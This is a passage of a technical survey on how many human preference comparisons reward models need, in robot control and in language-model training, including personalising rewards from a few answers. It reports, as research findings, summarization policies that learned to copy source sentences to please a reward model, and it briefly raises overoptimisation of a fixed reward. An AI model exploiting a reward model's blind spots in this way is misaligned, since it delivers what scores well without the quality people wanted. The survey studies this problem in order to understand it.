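The assumed labels of zero reward are slightly wrong. For one running robot, random steps earned a true reward of at most 0.007 out of 1, so zero was a good approximation. For a four-legged robot, some random steps earned almost the full reward, but the method still helped. The method failed when the researchers gave it recordings of an expert policy and labelled them as zero reward.

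Muslimani and Taylor added the head start to four existing methods and tested each on nine tasks with scripted labels. It significantly improved the final performance or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never significantly hurt. The table gives the results when the base method was PEBBLE. Scores for the first three tasks are out of 1,000, and the last two are success rates:

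| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | With the head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Hammering a nail | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |

The number of comparisons needed varies widely between tasks, even when the method is the same and the judge makes no mistakes. Attempts to hammer a nail still failed a third of the time after 7,500 comparisons, more than 150 times as many as the researchers used for the pole task.

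They then ran a study with 16 people, none of them authors. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up and balance with 40 comparisons, and twelve taught the pole on a cart with 48. On both tasks, the head start improved either final performance or learning speed over plain PEBBLE. On the cart task, people did about as well as the script.

Each person spent between an hour and an hour and a half, because the robot had to train between batches of questions. The cart task involved 96 comparisons, 48 for each method. At three to five seconds each, they would take less than ten minutes without pauses.

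### Getting more out of a small dataset

A neural network can fit 100 comparisons perfectly and still get other comparisons wrong. The usual loss makes this worse because widening the gap between two scores keeps lowering the loss even after the reward model ranks the pair correctly. The model therefore becomes extremely confident on the basis of a few answers.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, limited this with a small change to the labels. Instead of treating the chosen clip as certain to win, they give it a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the two scores is

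$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

which is 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Making the gap any wider increases the loss. (Assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time doesn't have this effect, because the loss still favours ever wider gaps.) Larger values of $\varepsilon$ worked better with few labels and smaller values with many, as one would expect if the main problem is overconfidence.

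The second half of the method addresses the policy's tendency to choose overrated actions. Bai and colleagues make a second, more cautious estimate of each action's long-term value, using only actions the robot has already tried, and penalise the policy for moving far from the actions that rank highest under that estimate. This is similar to pessimism. On a running task, it reduced the overestimate of the policy's value to 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods.

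On six tasks, using 100 to 4,000 scripted comparisons, the method averaged 94% of the score of a policy trained on the programmed reward, while the best earlier method reached 70%. The softened labels and the cautious estimate both contributed. With 100 comparisons on the running task, the method scored 714, compared with 609 without the softened labels, 580 without the cautious estimate and 492 without either.

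Bai and colleagues also taught four new behaviours from 50 human comparisons each, including a backflip with a one-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for their backflip. Only videos document the new behaviours, so it's hard to say whether the two backflips are equally good or how often training would succeed. The algorithms that trained the policies had also improved between the two studies.

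Another approach is to have the reward model label extra clips itself. SURF, a method from 2022, keeps these labels only when the reward model is confident, and also cuts clips in different places to create more examples. *LEASE* also generates the clips, using a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. These labels can be only as good as the reward model that produces them, so they should help least when human comparisons are scarcest. Muslimani and Taylor's results fit this pattern, though with wide margins of error. SURF outscored PEBBLE 551 to 350 on four-legged walking with 500 comparisons, but scored lower, 83 to 226, on the cart task with 48 comparisons.

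### Comparing clips from a fixed recording

The methods so far, apart from LEASE, let the robot keep practising while people answer. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) studied a setting closer to a single session. People compare clips from a fixed recording of past behaviour, and the reward learned from their answers scores every step of the recording. A policy then trains on the scored recording without acting in the environment, which suits a robot that could break something while it practises.

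Before testing any comparisons, Shin and colleagues checked whether the standard benchmarks could be used to tell a good reward from a useless one. They took 17 recordings from D4RL, a widely used collection, and replaced the rewards with zero or a constant. Many policies did about as well as before. In five of the ten recordings of a running robot and a hopping robot, a constant reward worked better than the true one. They called such benchmarks "ill-suited for evaluating learned rewards" and kept only five of the 17 recordings for their main tests.

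A useless reward can work for two reasons. First, policies that learn from recordings stay close to the recorded actions, to avoid situations that the data don't cover. With a reward of zero everywhere, the algorithm in these tests imitates the recording, so an expert recording produces an expert policy. Second, some recordings end when the robot falls over, so a positive constant reward favours longer episodes and teaches the robot to stay upright. Christiano and colleagues had noticed this effect in their own tasks and removed it by making every episode the same length.

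A useless reward is therefore the right baseline for any count of comparisons. On the scale that Shin and colleagues use, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The last column gives their results for randomly chosen pairs, which need only one session, and the constant-reward scores follow from their raw figures:

| Recording | Comparisons | Constant or zero reward | Reward learned from random pairs |
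|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 10–15 | 13 | 78 |
| Medium maze | 15 | −11 | 72 |
| Running robot, random actions | about 200 | 80 | 96 |

In the mazes, a handful of comparisons provided nearly all the useful information. The running robot had a higher final score of 96, but it scored 80 without any comparisons. Each score is an average of only three runs and is sensitive to outliers. With an average that gives less weight to extreme results, both mazes score about 90. Choosing the pairs in rounds gave better average scores on all three recordings but a worse one on a traffic-control task.

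The mazes are easy in one respect, because the recordings show a ball travelling between random points all over the maze and so contain the pieces of almost any route. One author taught the ball to circle an open maze anticlockwise. No recording contained a full circuit, so the policy joined segments from different journeys. With 25 comparisons, chosen in rounds, the ball also learned to reach a goal while avoiding a forbidden area.

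Six people then tried the method. Each answered 100 questions about random pairs in a single session, and the algorithm later selected which answers to train on. The best version scored 122.6 on the medium maze, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 44.8 for a random policy. All six people also successfully taught the circling behaviour. Pooling their answers gave a better result than most of them achieved alone, which suggests that 100 comparisons were not quite enough.

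Bai and colleagues also tested their method on fixed recordings, with human comparisons from an existing dataset. In two mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, their method averaged 58.7 over four recordings, and an established algorithm trained on the true reward averaged 58.8. On four recordings of hopping and walking robots, their method averaged 91.5 and the established algorithm 84.4. Their claim of a 29.7% improvement over the best earlier methods seems too strong, since the strongest competing method in the same table is only 5% behind in the mazes and 3% behind in hopping and walking. On robot-arm tasks, a different competing method did better than theirs.

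The hopping results should also be compared with those from an uninformative reward. One high score came from a recording of a partly trained hopping robot's experience, for which people had made 500 comparisons. Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward did better than the true one on a recording of the same type. The algorithms differ, so this doesn't prove that the 500 comparisons were useless, but it makes the high score only weak evidence that they were enough.

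### The counts side by side

The table below lists the main totals. In the rows marked "one session", people or a script judged pairs that didn't depend on earlier answers. In all other rows, the robot learned from some answers before the next questions were asked.

| Task | Study | Source of labels | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | Christiano and colleagues | Contractors; an author for two tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
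| Seven Atari games | Christiano and colleagues | Contractors | 5,500 each | Mixed; failed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflip | Christiano and colleagues | Authors | 900 | Consistent backflips |
| Backflip and three other new behaviours | Bai and colleagues | People | 50 each | Shown on video, with no score |
| Closing a window | Hejna and Sadigh | One expert, after scripted pre-training | 64 | Better than PEBBLE, which failed |
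| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Muslimani and Taylor | 12 participants | 48 each | Better than PEBBLE, and similar to scripted labels |
| Medium maze | Shin and colleagues | Six participants, one session | 100 each | 122.6, against 134.6 with the true reward |
| Hopping, from a recording | Bai and colleagues | People, one session | 500 | 85.3, against 83.1 with the true reward; a poor test |
| Small maze | Shin and colleagues | Script, one session | 10–15 | 78% of the way from a random policy to the true reward |
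| Six robot-arm tasks | Hejna and Sadigh | Script, after 1.5 million comparisons on other tasks | 200–2,500 | Nearly 100% success on almost all |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | Bai and colleagues | Script | 4,000 | 81% success |
| Hammering a nail | Muslimani and Taylor | Script | 7,500 | 66% success |

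## How many comparisons language models have needed

Researchers can't write a program that scores a summary or an answer the way a person would, so for language models they usually measure held-out accuracy. The comparisons also take much longer than the few seconds a person needs to compare two robot clips. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling. Even if that means only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average.

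### What one point of accuracy is worth

Noisy labels make gains in held-out accuracy look smaller than they are. If the labels are right 75% of the time, a perfect reward model scores only 75%, and each one-point gain in measured accuracy reflects a two-point gain in true accuracy. A rise from 68% to 71.5% then means the reward model is right 93% of the time instead of 86%, so it makes half as many mistakes.

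Detecting such a gain takes a large test set. When measured accuracy is near 70%, its standard error is about 2 points with 500 test comparisons and 0.6 points with 5,500. The estimated difference between two reward models is usually a little more precise if both are tested on the same comparisons. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons of their web-searching system's answers, trained their final reward models on about 16,000, and used the remaining 5,500 only for evaluation. A developer with one session has to include the test comparisons in the total too.

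### The counts from 2019 to 2021

Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 labels to change a language model's style. The model had to continue passages from books, cheerfully in one task and with vivid description in the other. Human judges preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time on the first task and 86% on the second. Using more labels didn't improve the results, and using fewer made them worse. The pretrained model could probably already tell cheerful writing from gloomy writing, so it only had to learn from the labels which kind people wanted.

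Summarization policies trained with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, with more labels collected as each policy trained, gave erratic results. On Reddit posts, judges preferred the 60,000-label policy to the 15,000-label one 79% of the time, but to the 30,000-label one only 40% of the time. On news articles, they preferred it to the 15,000-label policy 47% of the time and to the 30,000-label one 62% of the time. Variation between training runs could explain much of this inconsistency.

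The larger problem was that the 60,000-label policies had learned to copy. They took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even more. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers had checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. More labels of the same kind would only have made the reward model match this shortcut more closely.

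The next two projects measured how accuracy grows with the number of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of held-out accuracy, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added a little over 3 points. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points. Trained on all the data, a 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single person.

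Nakano and colleagues found the opposite. Doubling the comparisons added about 1.8 points, while doubling the reward model's size added only about 0.4, though the size trend was noisy. Their 16,000 training comparisons were enough to train a useful reward model. When the largest reward model picked the best of 64 answers, people preferred its pick to the language model's ordinary answer 68% of the time, and to answers people had written using the same browser 56% of the time. The language model had learned to use the browser from about 6,000 human demonstrations, so the second result isn't due to the comparisons alone.

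### What ten times as many comparisons buys

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a formula for this kind of growth. (This is Yuntao Bai of Anthropic, not the Bai who worked on STAR.) For reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, they found

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

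where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. They don't give the base of the logarithm next to the formula, but elsewhere in the paper they write that log(64) is about 4.2, which is true of the natural logarithm. On that reading, doubling the comparisons adds 1.0 point and collecting ten times as many adds 3.5. (With base 10, the gains would be only 0.5 and 1.5 points.) For their largest reward model, with 52 billion parameters, the formula gives:

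| Comparisons | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.1% |
| 16,000 | 69.1% |
| 80,000 | 71.5% |
| 160,000 | 72.6% |
| 800,000 | 75.0% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, since the fit used fewer than 100,000 helpfulness comparisons. The growth can't continue at this rate forever, because if the labels were right 75% of the time, a reward model would reach the highest possible score at about 800,000 comparisons.

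Predicted accuracy grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so each additional comparison raises it less. Adding 1,000 comparisons to a set of 8,000 raises it by 0.18 points, while adding them to a set of 80,000 raises it by 0.02. The later gains may still be worthwhile, because going from 8,000 to 80,000 comparisons halves the reward model's mistakes if the labels are right 75% of the time.

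Bai and colleagues passed through the data once and recorded the reward model's accuracy along the way, so they got the whole curve from a single training run instead of training a separate model for each dataset size. A developer can do this with any dataset, though a run designed to stop at 8,000 comparisons might do slightly better than a longer run at the same point.

The formula also leaves out the reward models' earlier training on a large number of comparisons that the researchers constructed from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Taken literally, the formula predicts 55% accuracy from a single helpfulness comparison. That would be absurd for a model with no earlier training on preferences, but it's less surprising for one already trained to predict which answers StackExchange users vote for. A developer who skips this earlier training may need more comparisons than the formula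 predicts.

The fit doesn't hold for other data, either. Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gave less regular curves. When Bai and colleagues trained on Stiennon's summary comparisons, they found a sharp change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted. They suggested this might be because a model with about 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. A similar jump may explain part of the large gain that Stiennon and colleagues found when they increased model size.

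### Returns from public datasets

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on growing portions of the four public datasets from their label-flipping experiment and found that the gain from each doubling of the data depends heavily on the dataset. The four datasets, which ranged from about 30,000 to 200,000 examples, were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, UltraFeedback (judged by GPT-4), a set of human votes from Arena, and SafeRLHF (about safety). SafeRLHF had the highest average gains, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling. On every dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller models.

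They also measured what fraction of each dataset was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy. It was only 10–25% for Anthropic's data, depending on the model, and at least half for SafeRLHF. But 95% is a low threshold, so the first result doesn't show that most of Anthropic's comparisons were redundant. If the final accuracy is 70%, the threshold is 66.5%. Bai's formula predicts that same 3.5-point gap after removing nine tenths of the data, so accuracy that is still growing logarithmically looks saturated on this measure.

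The results on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, are stronger evidence that a dataset's size can matter less than its content. Adding data often did not raise the score and sometimes lowered it. Whatever the number of examples, UltraFeedback was best for chat, Anthropic's data for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's data, presumably in the safety category.

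One group of researchers concluded that about 10,000 examples, or 10% of a dataset, can be enough. This is reasonable for a test whose prompts differ from the training prompts, because later examples mostly teach the reward model more about the dataset's own kind of question. It doesn't show that a developer should stop at 10,000 when the comparisons match the intended use. At the time, the best reward models on RewardBench had been trained on between 10,000 and more than 700,000 preference examples, and they ranged from 8 billion to 340 billion parameters. When Meta developed its Llama 2 language models, it found that reward model accuracy was still improving with 2.9 million examples.

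More recent experiments have used anywhere from about 10,500 human-judged pairs (ResponseRank, 2025) to more than 155,000 (Driss and colleagues, 2026).

### Synthesising comparisons from a small set

A developer who can't collect more comparisons can try to generate them. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, developed a method called LENS that does this without writing any new text:

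1. A language model reads each prompt and response and converts them into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text.
2. A small neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding into 16 numbers and to reconstruct the original from them. An extra term in its loss keeps preferred and rejected responses apart.
3. The method adds random noise to the 16 numbers and reconstructs full embeddings from the result. These correspond to slightly different responses that nobody has written.
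4. It pairs variants of preferred responses with variants of rejected ones and assumes that the preferred side still wins.
5. A small reward model trains on the embeddings of both the real and the synthetic pairs, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The assumption in step 4 is safe only if the noise is small. Let $\Delta$ be the score gap between the two real responses under the best possible reward function, and $\hat\Delta$ the gap between their synthetic variants. Tao and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

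$$\hat\Delta \ge \Delta - c_1\,\sigma\sqrt{d} - c_2\,\varepsilon$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $d$ is the number of compressed values, $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. With $d = 16$ and a noise variance of 0.01, the term $\sigma\sqrt d$ is 0.4. With a variance of 1 it is 4, and the order of many pairs could reverse. The guarantee is weakest for close pairs, whose gap is small to begin with. It also assumes that the original label was right, so a slip by an annotator turns into several wrong comparisons.

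They started with 1,000 real comparisons from each of two datasets. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 16 responses, which a separate gold reward model then scored. The table shows the average scores when synthesis expanded the data to eight times its original size. In the text-based alternative, a language model wrote new responses, an existing reward model ranked them, and a full language model trained on the results:

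| Dataset | LENS reward model, real data only | LENS, 8× data | Text-based synthesis, 8× data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 1.43 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.78 | 1.48 | 1.23 |

LENS did better even though the text-based method received new information about preferences from the existing reward model. LENS took 0.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.2 hours for the text-based method. In another test, the researchers trained policies on responses picked by each kind of reward model, and GPT-4 preferred the policy based on LENS 61% of the time.

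Synthetic pairs can't add information about what people want, so the gain probably comes from preventing overfitting. A reward model trained on only 1,000 examples can give very different scores to nearly identical responses, and training on slight variations discourages this. But adding noise directly to the original embeddings barely helped. The amount of noise also mattered. With four times as much data, LENS scored 1.96 with a noise variance of 0.01 but only 1.51 with a variance of 1.

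Collecting more real comparisons still helped more than synthesizing them. With 100 real comparisons, synthesis raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, while 1,000 real comparisons gave 1.43 without any synthesis. Variations on the original comparisons also won't test for invented details if the originals never do. All these scores come from a gold model, so they don't show how many fewer human comparisons LENS would need to reach a given held-out accuracy.

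### Why the counts disagree

A stronger base model reduces the number of comparisons needed, but by very different amounts. In the last column, the published trends give the increase in data that would raise accuracy as much as replacing a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with a 6.7-billion-parameter one:

| Study | Gain from doubling the comparisons | Gain from doubling the model | Equivalent increase in data |
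|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | 15 times |
| Nakano and colleagues | 1.8 points | 0.4 points | 1.4 times |
| Bai and colleagues | 1.0 point | 0.5 points | 2 times |

A larger model can also make the choice of pairs less important. Shen and colleagues compared random pairs with an equal number of pairs whose two responses had dissimilar embeddings. The dissimilar pairs often made a reward model with 350 million parameters more accurate, but they made little difference for models with a billion or more.

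Narrow tasks need fewer comparisons because the reward model has less to learn. Ziegler and colleagues used the same 774-million-parameter language model for style and for summaries. They needed 5,000 labels to make its writing cheerful, but 60,000 weren't clearly enough for summaries, which have to be accurate, complete and short. A count for one task may be useless for another. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. More helpfulness comparisons wouldn't fix this, but larger models trained on both kinds of comparison did better on both.

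Label quality may explain why two projects with similar numbers of labels produced such different summaries. When Ziegler's team chose the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the hired labellers only 46%. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers more carefully and gave them regular feedback. On pairs of summaries, these labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Stiennon's team used about 65,000 comparisons to train policies whose summaries people preferred to the human-written ones, without the wholesale copying. Their models were also larger and had first learned from human-written summaries, so better labels weren't the only reason for the difference.

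Developers can also design the task to produce cleaner labels. Nakano and colleagues attached quotations from web pages to each answer, so labellers could check a claim against a source instead of researching it themselves. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons where the labeller expressed only the weakest preference. This removed many nearly random labels from the data, but it also makes the held-out test easier.

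Despite this filter, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts its own labellers' choices, which may be easier when there are few labellers. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their crowdworkers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. A reward model could score well by learning these people's habits, and the score wouldn't measure how well it predicts anyone else's choices.

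The difficulty of the test can matter more than any of these factors. Stiennon and colleagues gave the same 6.7-billion-parameter reward model several tests:

| Test | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a correct summary to one that swaps who did what | 97.2% | – |
| Prefer a summary after a person has improved it | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| The same, when the improvement made it shorter | 62.6% | 76.4% |
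| Predict choices between summaries of news articles | 66.5% | 66.9% |

Every row has the same number of training comparisons, 65,000. The third result shows that they left the reward model with a bias towards long summaries, so the first result alone is not enough to conclude that 65,000 is far more than needed. On news articles, the reward model scored 66.5%, nearly as good as a person's score, although it had trained only on Reddit posts.

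Preferences also become harder to predict as the outputs improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses had high scores. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them. Stiennon's reward models agreed with people only 62% of the time when both summaries came from policies already trained on human feedback.

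## Learning one person's preferences in a single sitting

Nobody will answer tens of thousands of questions to teach a system their taste. At nearly two minutes each, as in the summary project, 20 comparisons take more than half an hour. Twenty answers are too few for a neural network to learn what makes a good response, but it can learn which qualities people care about from other people's comparisons. It then needs the new person's answers only to learn how much they care about each quality.

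### Shared components and personal weights

The reward for person $i$ is a weighted sum:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top\phi(x,y) = w_{i1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{iJ}\,\phi_J(x,y)$$

Each component $\phi_j$ gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score that is the same for every person. The weights $w_i$ are specific to one person. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that this person prefers one response to another, based on the difference between their personal rewards for the two responses.

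Three groups proposed this model at about the same time. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, restrict each person's weights to positive numbers that sum to one. At Google DeepMind, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call the components reward features. All three work in roughly the same way:

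1. The developer collects comparisons from many people and records who made each one.
2. A network learns the components and everybody's weights together, by predicting each person's choices.
3. The developer freezes the components.
4. A new person answers a few questions, and logistic regression finds the weights that best fit the answers.
5. The system writes several responses to each new prompt and keeps the one with the highest personal reward. (Other methods use the weights to steer the writing directly.)

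To learn a new person's preferences from a few answers, a reward model needs training data that identifies who made each judgment. Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained as if everyone had the same taste, and refitted only its last layer to ten answers from each new person. Accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 62.6% without personal fitting. With components learned from data that identified the raters, ten answers gave 70.5%. Anthropic's released comparisons don't identify the raters, so they would be of little use for learning such components.

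Step 2 is hard because many solutions fit equally well. For example, doubling every weight and halving every component leaves all the rewards unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training became much more stable when they started from a standard matrix factorisation of the table of answers and penalised large weights. The components have no names, but prompting GPT-4 with the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each one produced suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

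### What twenty answers can pin down

Suppose there are four components: detail, formality, warmth and technical language. A new person answers 20 questions, and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit on every component, in evenly varied combinations. Adding up the Fisher information from the 20 answers gives roughly:

| Component | True weight | Standard error | Chance of getting the sign right |
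|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1.0 | 0.59 | 96% |
| Formality | −1.0 | 0.59 | 96% |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0.55 | 82% |
| Technical language | 0 | 0.54 | – |

These answers are enough to find the two strong tastes, but there is almost a one in five chance of concluding that the person dislikes warmth. They also can't show whether the person is indifferent to technical language or mildly likes or dislikes it.

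The answers show how the person trades one quality against another better than they show how strongly the person feels. If one response is more detailed and more formal than the other, the true difference in reward is 0, with a standard error of 0.65. If it is more detailed and less formal, the true difference is 2, with a standard error of 0.98. We would know that the person usually picks the more detailed, less formal response, but not whether they pick it 74% of the time or 95%.

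Varying all the components at once gives more precise estimates in a short sitting than asking five questions about each component separately, which would raise the standard errors to between 0.9 and 1.0. The 20 answers still can't reveal a preference for a quality that isn't among the components.

More components can describe people better, but they require estimating more weights. With 40 answers per person, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six components.

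### What the experiments found

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) used no explicit weights. It put a person's earlier choices into a language model's prompt and trained the model to prefer the response that the same person would choose next. The training covered many simulated people, so the model learned to infer a person's taste from a few examples. Barreto and colleagues had put ten choices into the prompts of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro without this training, and both models predicted the next choice no better than chance.

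The table lists the main results for people whose answers had played no part in the earlier training.

| Study | New people | Answers each | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 real volunteers | 15 | GPT-4o's default response | 67% win rate |
| Singh and colleagues | 50 real participants | 9 | The same language model before training | 68% win rate |
| Singh and colleagues | Simulated, from a project with 1,500 | 8 | The same language model before training | 82.6% win rate |
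| Bose and colleagues | 643 real users | About 4 | One shared reward model | 71.0% accuracy, against 61.0% |
| Bose and colleagues | 20 real annotators | 50 | One shared reward model | 66.7% accuracy, against 64.3% |
| Bose and colleagues | 1,000 simulated | 9 | One shared reward model | 93.3% accuracy, against 86.4% |
| Barreto and colleagues | 500 simulated | 30 | One shared reward model | 76.6% accuracy, against 62.6% |

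The two human win rates are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of personalisation. A response can beat the default because it suits this person or because most people would prefer it. In Singh and colleagues' simulated test, a model trained with the same loss, apparently without any personal examples, beat the baseline 72.4% of the time. Personal examples therefore account for only about ten points of the personalised model's 82.6% win rate. Showing volunteers some responses tailored to someone else would separate the two effects.

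The 95% confidence interval for the PReF result runs from 57.4% to 76.6%, about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 judgements were independent. Some volunteers probably benefited much more than others.

The gain of ten points from four answers is surprisingly large, and part of it may reflect a weak baseline. The real users in that test came from PRISM, and the shared reward model had trained on only about 2,500 of their comparisons. In the test with 20 annotators, who had judged Reddit summaries, the gain fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when Bose and colleagues trained the shared model on 3,000 comparisons instead of 2,000.

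Simulated people make preferences easier to learn. Bose and colleagues generated each simulated user's taste as a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the form their method assumes. Singh and colleagues rewrote vague descriptions of simulated people until each description implied definite choices, which reduced the average uncertainty about an answer from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. An uncertainty of 0.13 nats corresponds to a person who gives the same answer about 97% of the time, whereas the people who judged chatbot responses again after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time.

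The complexity of the simulated people also affects how many answers a method seems to need. With PReF, five answers were enough to beat a shared reward model, but in one of the two test datasets each simulated person had only two traits, drawn from seven attributes, which allows 84 kinds of people. Barreto and colleagues' simulated people each liked or disliked 13 features, such as sentence length and the share of adverbs, which allows 8,192 kinds. Five answers can produce only 32 patterns, so they can't come close to identifying the person. Accuracy was 58.9% with five answers, below the shared model's 62.6%, and rose to 70.5% with ten, 76.6% with 30 and 79.0% with 90. Real tastes could be simpler or more complicated than those in either simulation, so neither result establishes how many questions a developer should ask.

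### People unlike those in the shared data

A later comparison of these methods gave much less favourable results. The 2026 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* tested them on simulated users with very diverse tastes, again built from ten reward models. For new users, a single shared reward model was 90.5% accurate, compared with 88.6% for LoRe and 81.1% for PReF. PReF had scored 94.4% on users from its training data, so its components or weights evidently didn't transfer well. The paper's own method scored highest, at 95.1%, though researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Still, the LoRe and PReF results show that personalisation can do worse than using one reward model for everyone.

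The shared components may leave out something that matters to the new person. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) likewise notes that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn. If nobody in the shared data cared about humour, there may be no component for it. The fit would then attribute a liking for funny responses to whatever went with humour in the 20 pairs, perhaps informality.

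Barreto and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by drawing the training raters and the new users from populations with different mixes of likes and dislikes. Both the personalised and the shared model became less accurate, but the shared model's accuracy fell much more. But the same 13 features still determined everyone's choices, so the test doesn't cover a person who cares about a fourteenth. PReF's results with volunteers are better evidence here, because its components came entirely from simulated people and were still useful.

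Recruiting more people for the shared stage should help, as it does for an ordinary reward model. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between a reward model's average loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater. But learning useful components takes several answers from each person, because one answer can't show which tastes go together in the same person.

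A developer could also fall back on the shared model whenever the personal one predicts worse, but it is hard to tell when that happens from a short sitting. With 15 test answers and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is 12 percentage points. Questions chosen to clarify the uncertain weights would help more. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes this for robots when human input has left some features unclear, though those features must already be on the robot's list.

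### Fatigue and order within the sitting

In Singh and colleagues' human study, the responses averaged about 250 words, so a participant who read both responses in all 20 comparisons read about 10,000 words.

Tired people may start to guess. If the last five of 20 answers are guesses, the fitted weights shrink by a quarter or more. Their relative sizes should change little if every component varies throughout the sitting. But if the developer leaves all the questions about warmth until the end, the fitted weight for warmth will be close to zero even if the person cares about it.

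The PReF study used the first 15 answers to learn each volunteer's weights and the last 15 to test them, so fatigue would mainly have affected the test. Guessing pulls a win rate towards 50%. If a quarter of the test answers were guesses, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 65%. The published win rates in both human studies pool all the test questions, so we can't tell from them whether people became less reliable towards the end.

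The position of a response can matter too. Someone who tends to pick whichever response comes first will seem to like detail if the detailed one usually comes first. Singh and colleagues randomised the order of both questions and responses, which prevents this bias across participants. Randomising works less well for an individual, because each person sees only one order and chance can still put most of the detailed responses first. For 20 questions, it's better to balance the positions deliberately. The developer can also add a constant to the score gap to represent a preference for the first response, though this adds one more number to estimate.

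Singh and colleagues used a stricter safeguard with simulated people. They had their labelling model judge each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. With a real person, this would double the length of the sitting and make fatigue worse, and the person might remember their earlier answer.

### When the person comes back

One sitting isn't enough to tell a person's lasting tastes from their mood that day. Neither human study of personalised responses tests whether the learned preferences last, since the questions used for learning and testing came from the same set of 20 or 30 questions for each person. Singh and colleagues describe their study as "strictly non-longitudinal".

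The Reddit annotators in Bose and colleagues' test had each judged about 4,000 pairs, which must have taken many sittings. The researchers drew each person's 50 answers at random from half of those judgments and tested on the other half. The small gain shows that some personal differences last long enough to be useful, but not whether answers from one day predict choices on a later day. Fitting the weights to an annotator's earliest comparisons and testing them on the latest would show this, if the records include dates.

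After a second sitting, the developer can keep the components fixed and refit only a handful of weights. If the person's taste hasn't changed, combining two sets of 20 answers reduces the standard error on the weight for detail from 0.59 to about 0.42. If it has changed, the developer shouldn't combine them, but two short sittings rarely provide enough data to tell. The difference between two separate estimates has a standard error of about 0.83, so the weight would have to move by about 1.6, enough to turn a strong liking for detail into a definite dislike, before we could be reasonably confident that it had moved.

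## How much optimisation a fixed set of comparisons can support

After the session, the developer still has to choose how hard to search for outputs that the reward model scores highly. Searching too hard leads to overoptimisation, and the developer can't collect more human judgements to find out where it begins.

### How selection finds a reward model's errors

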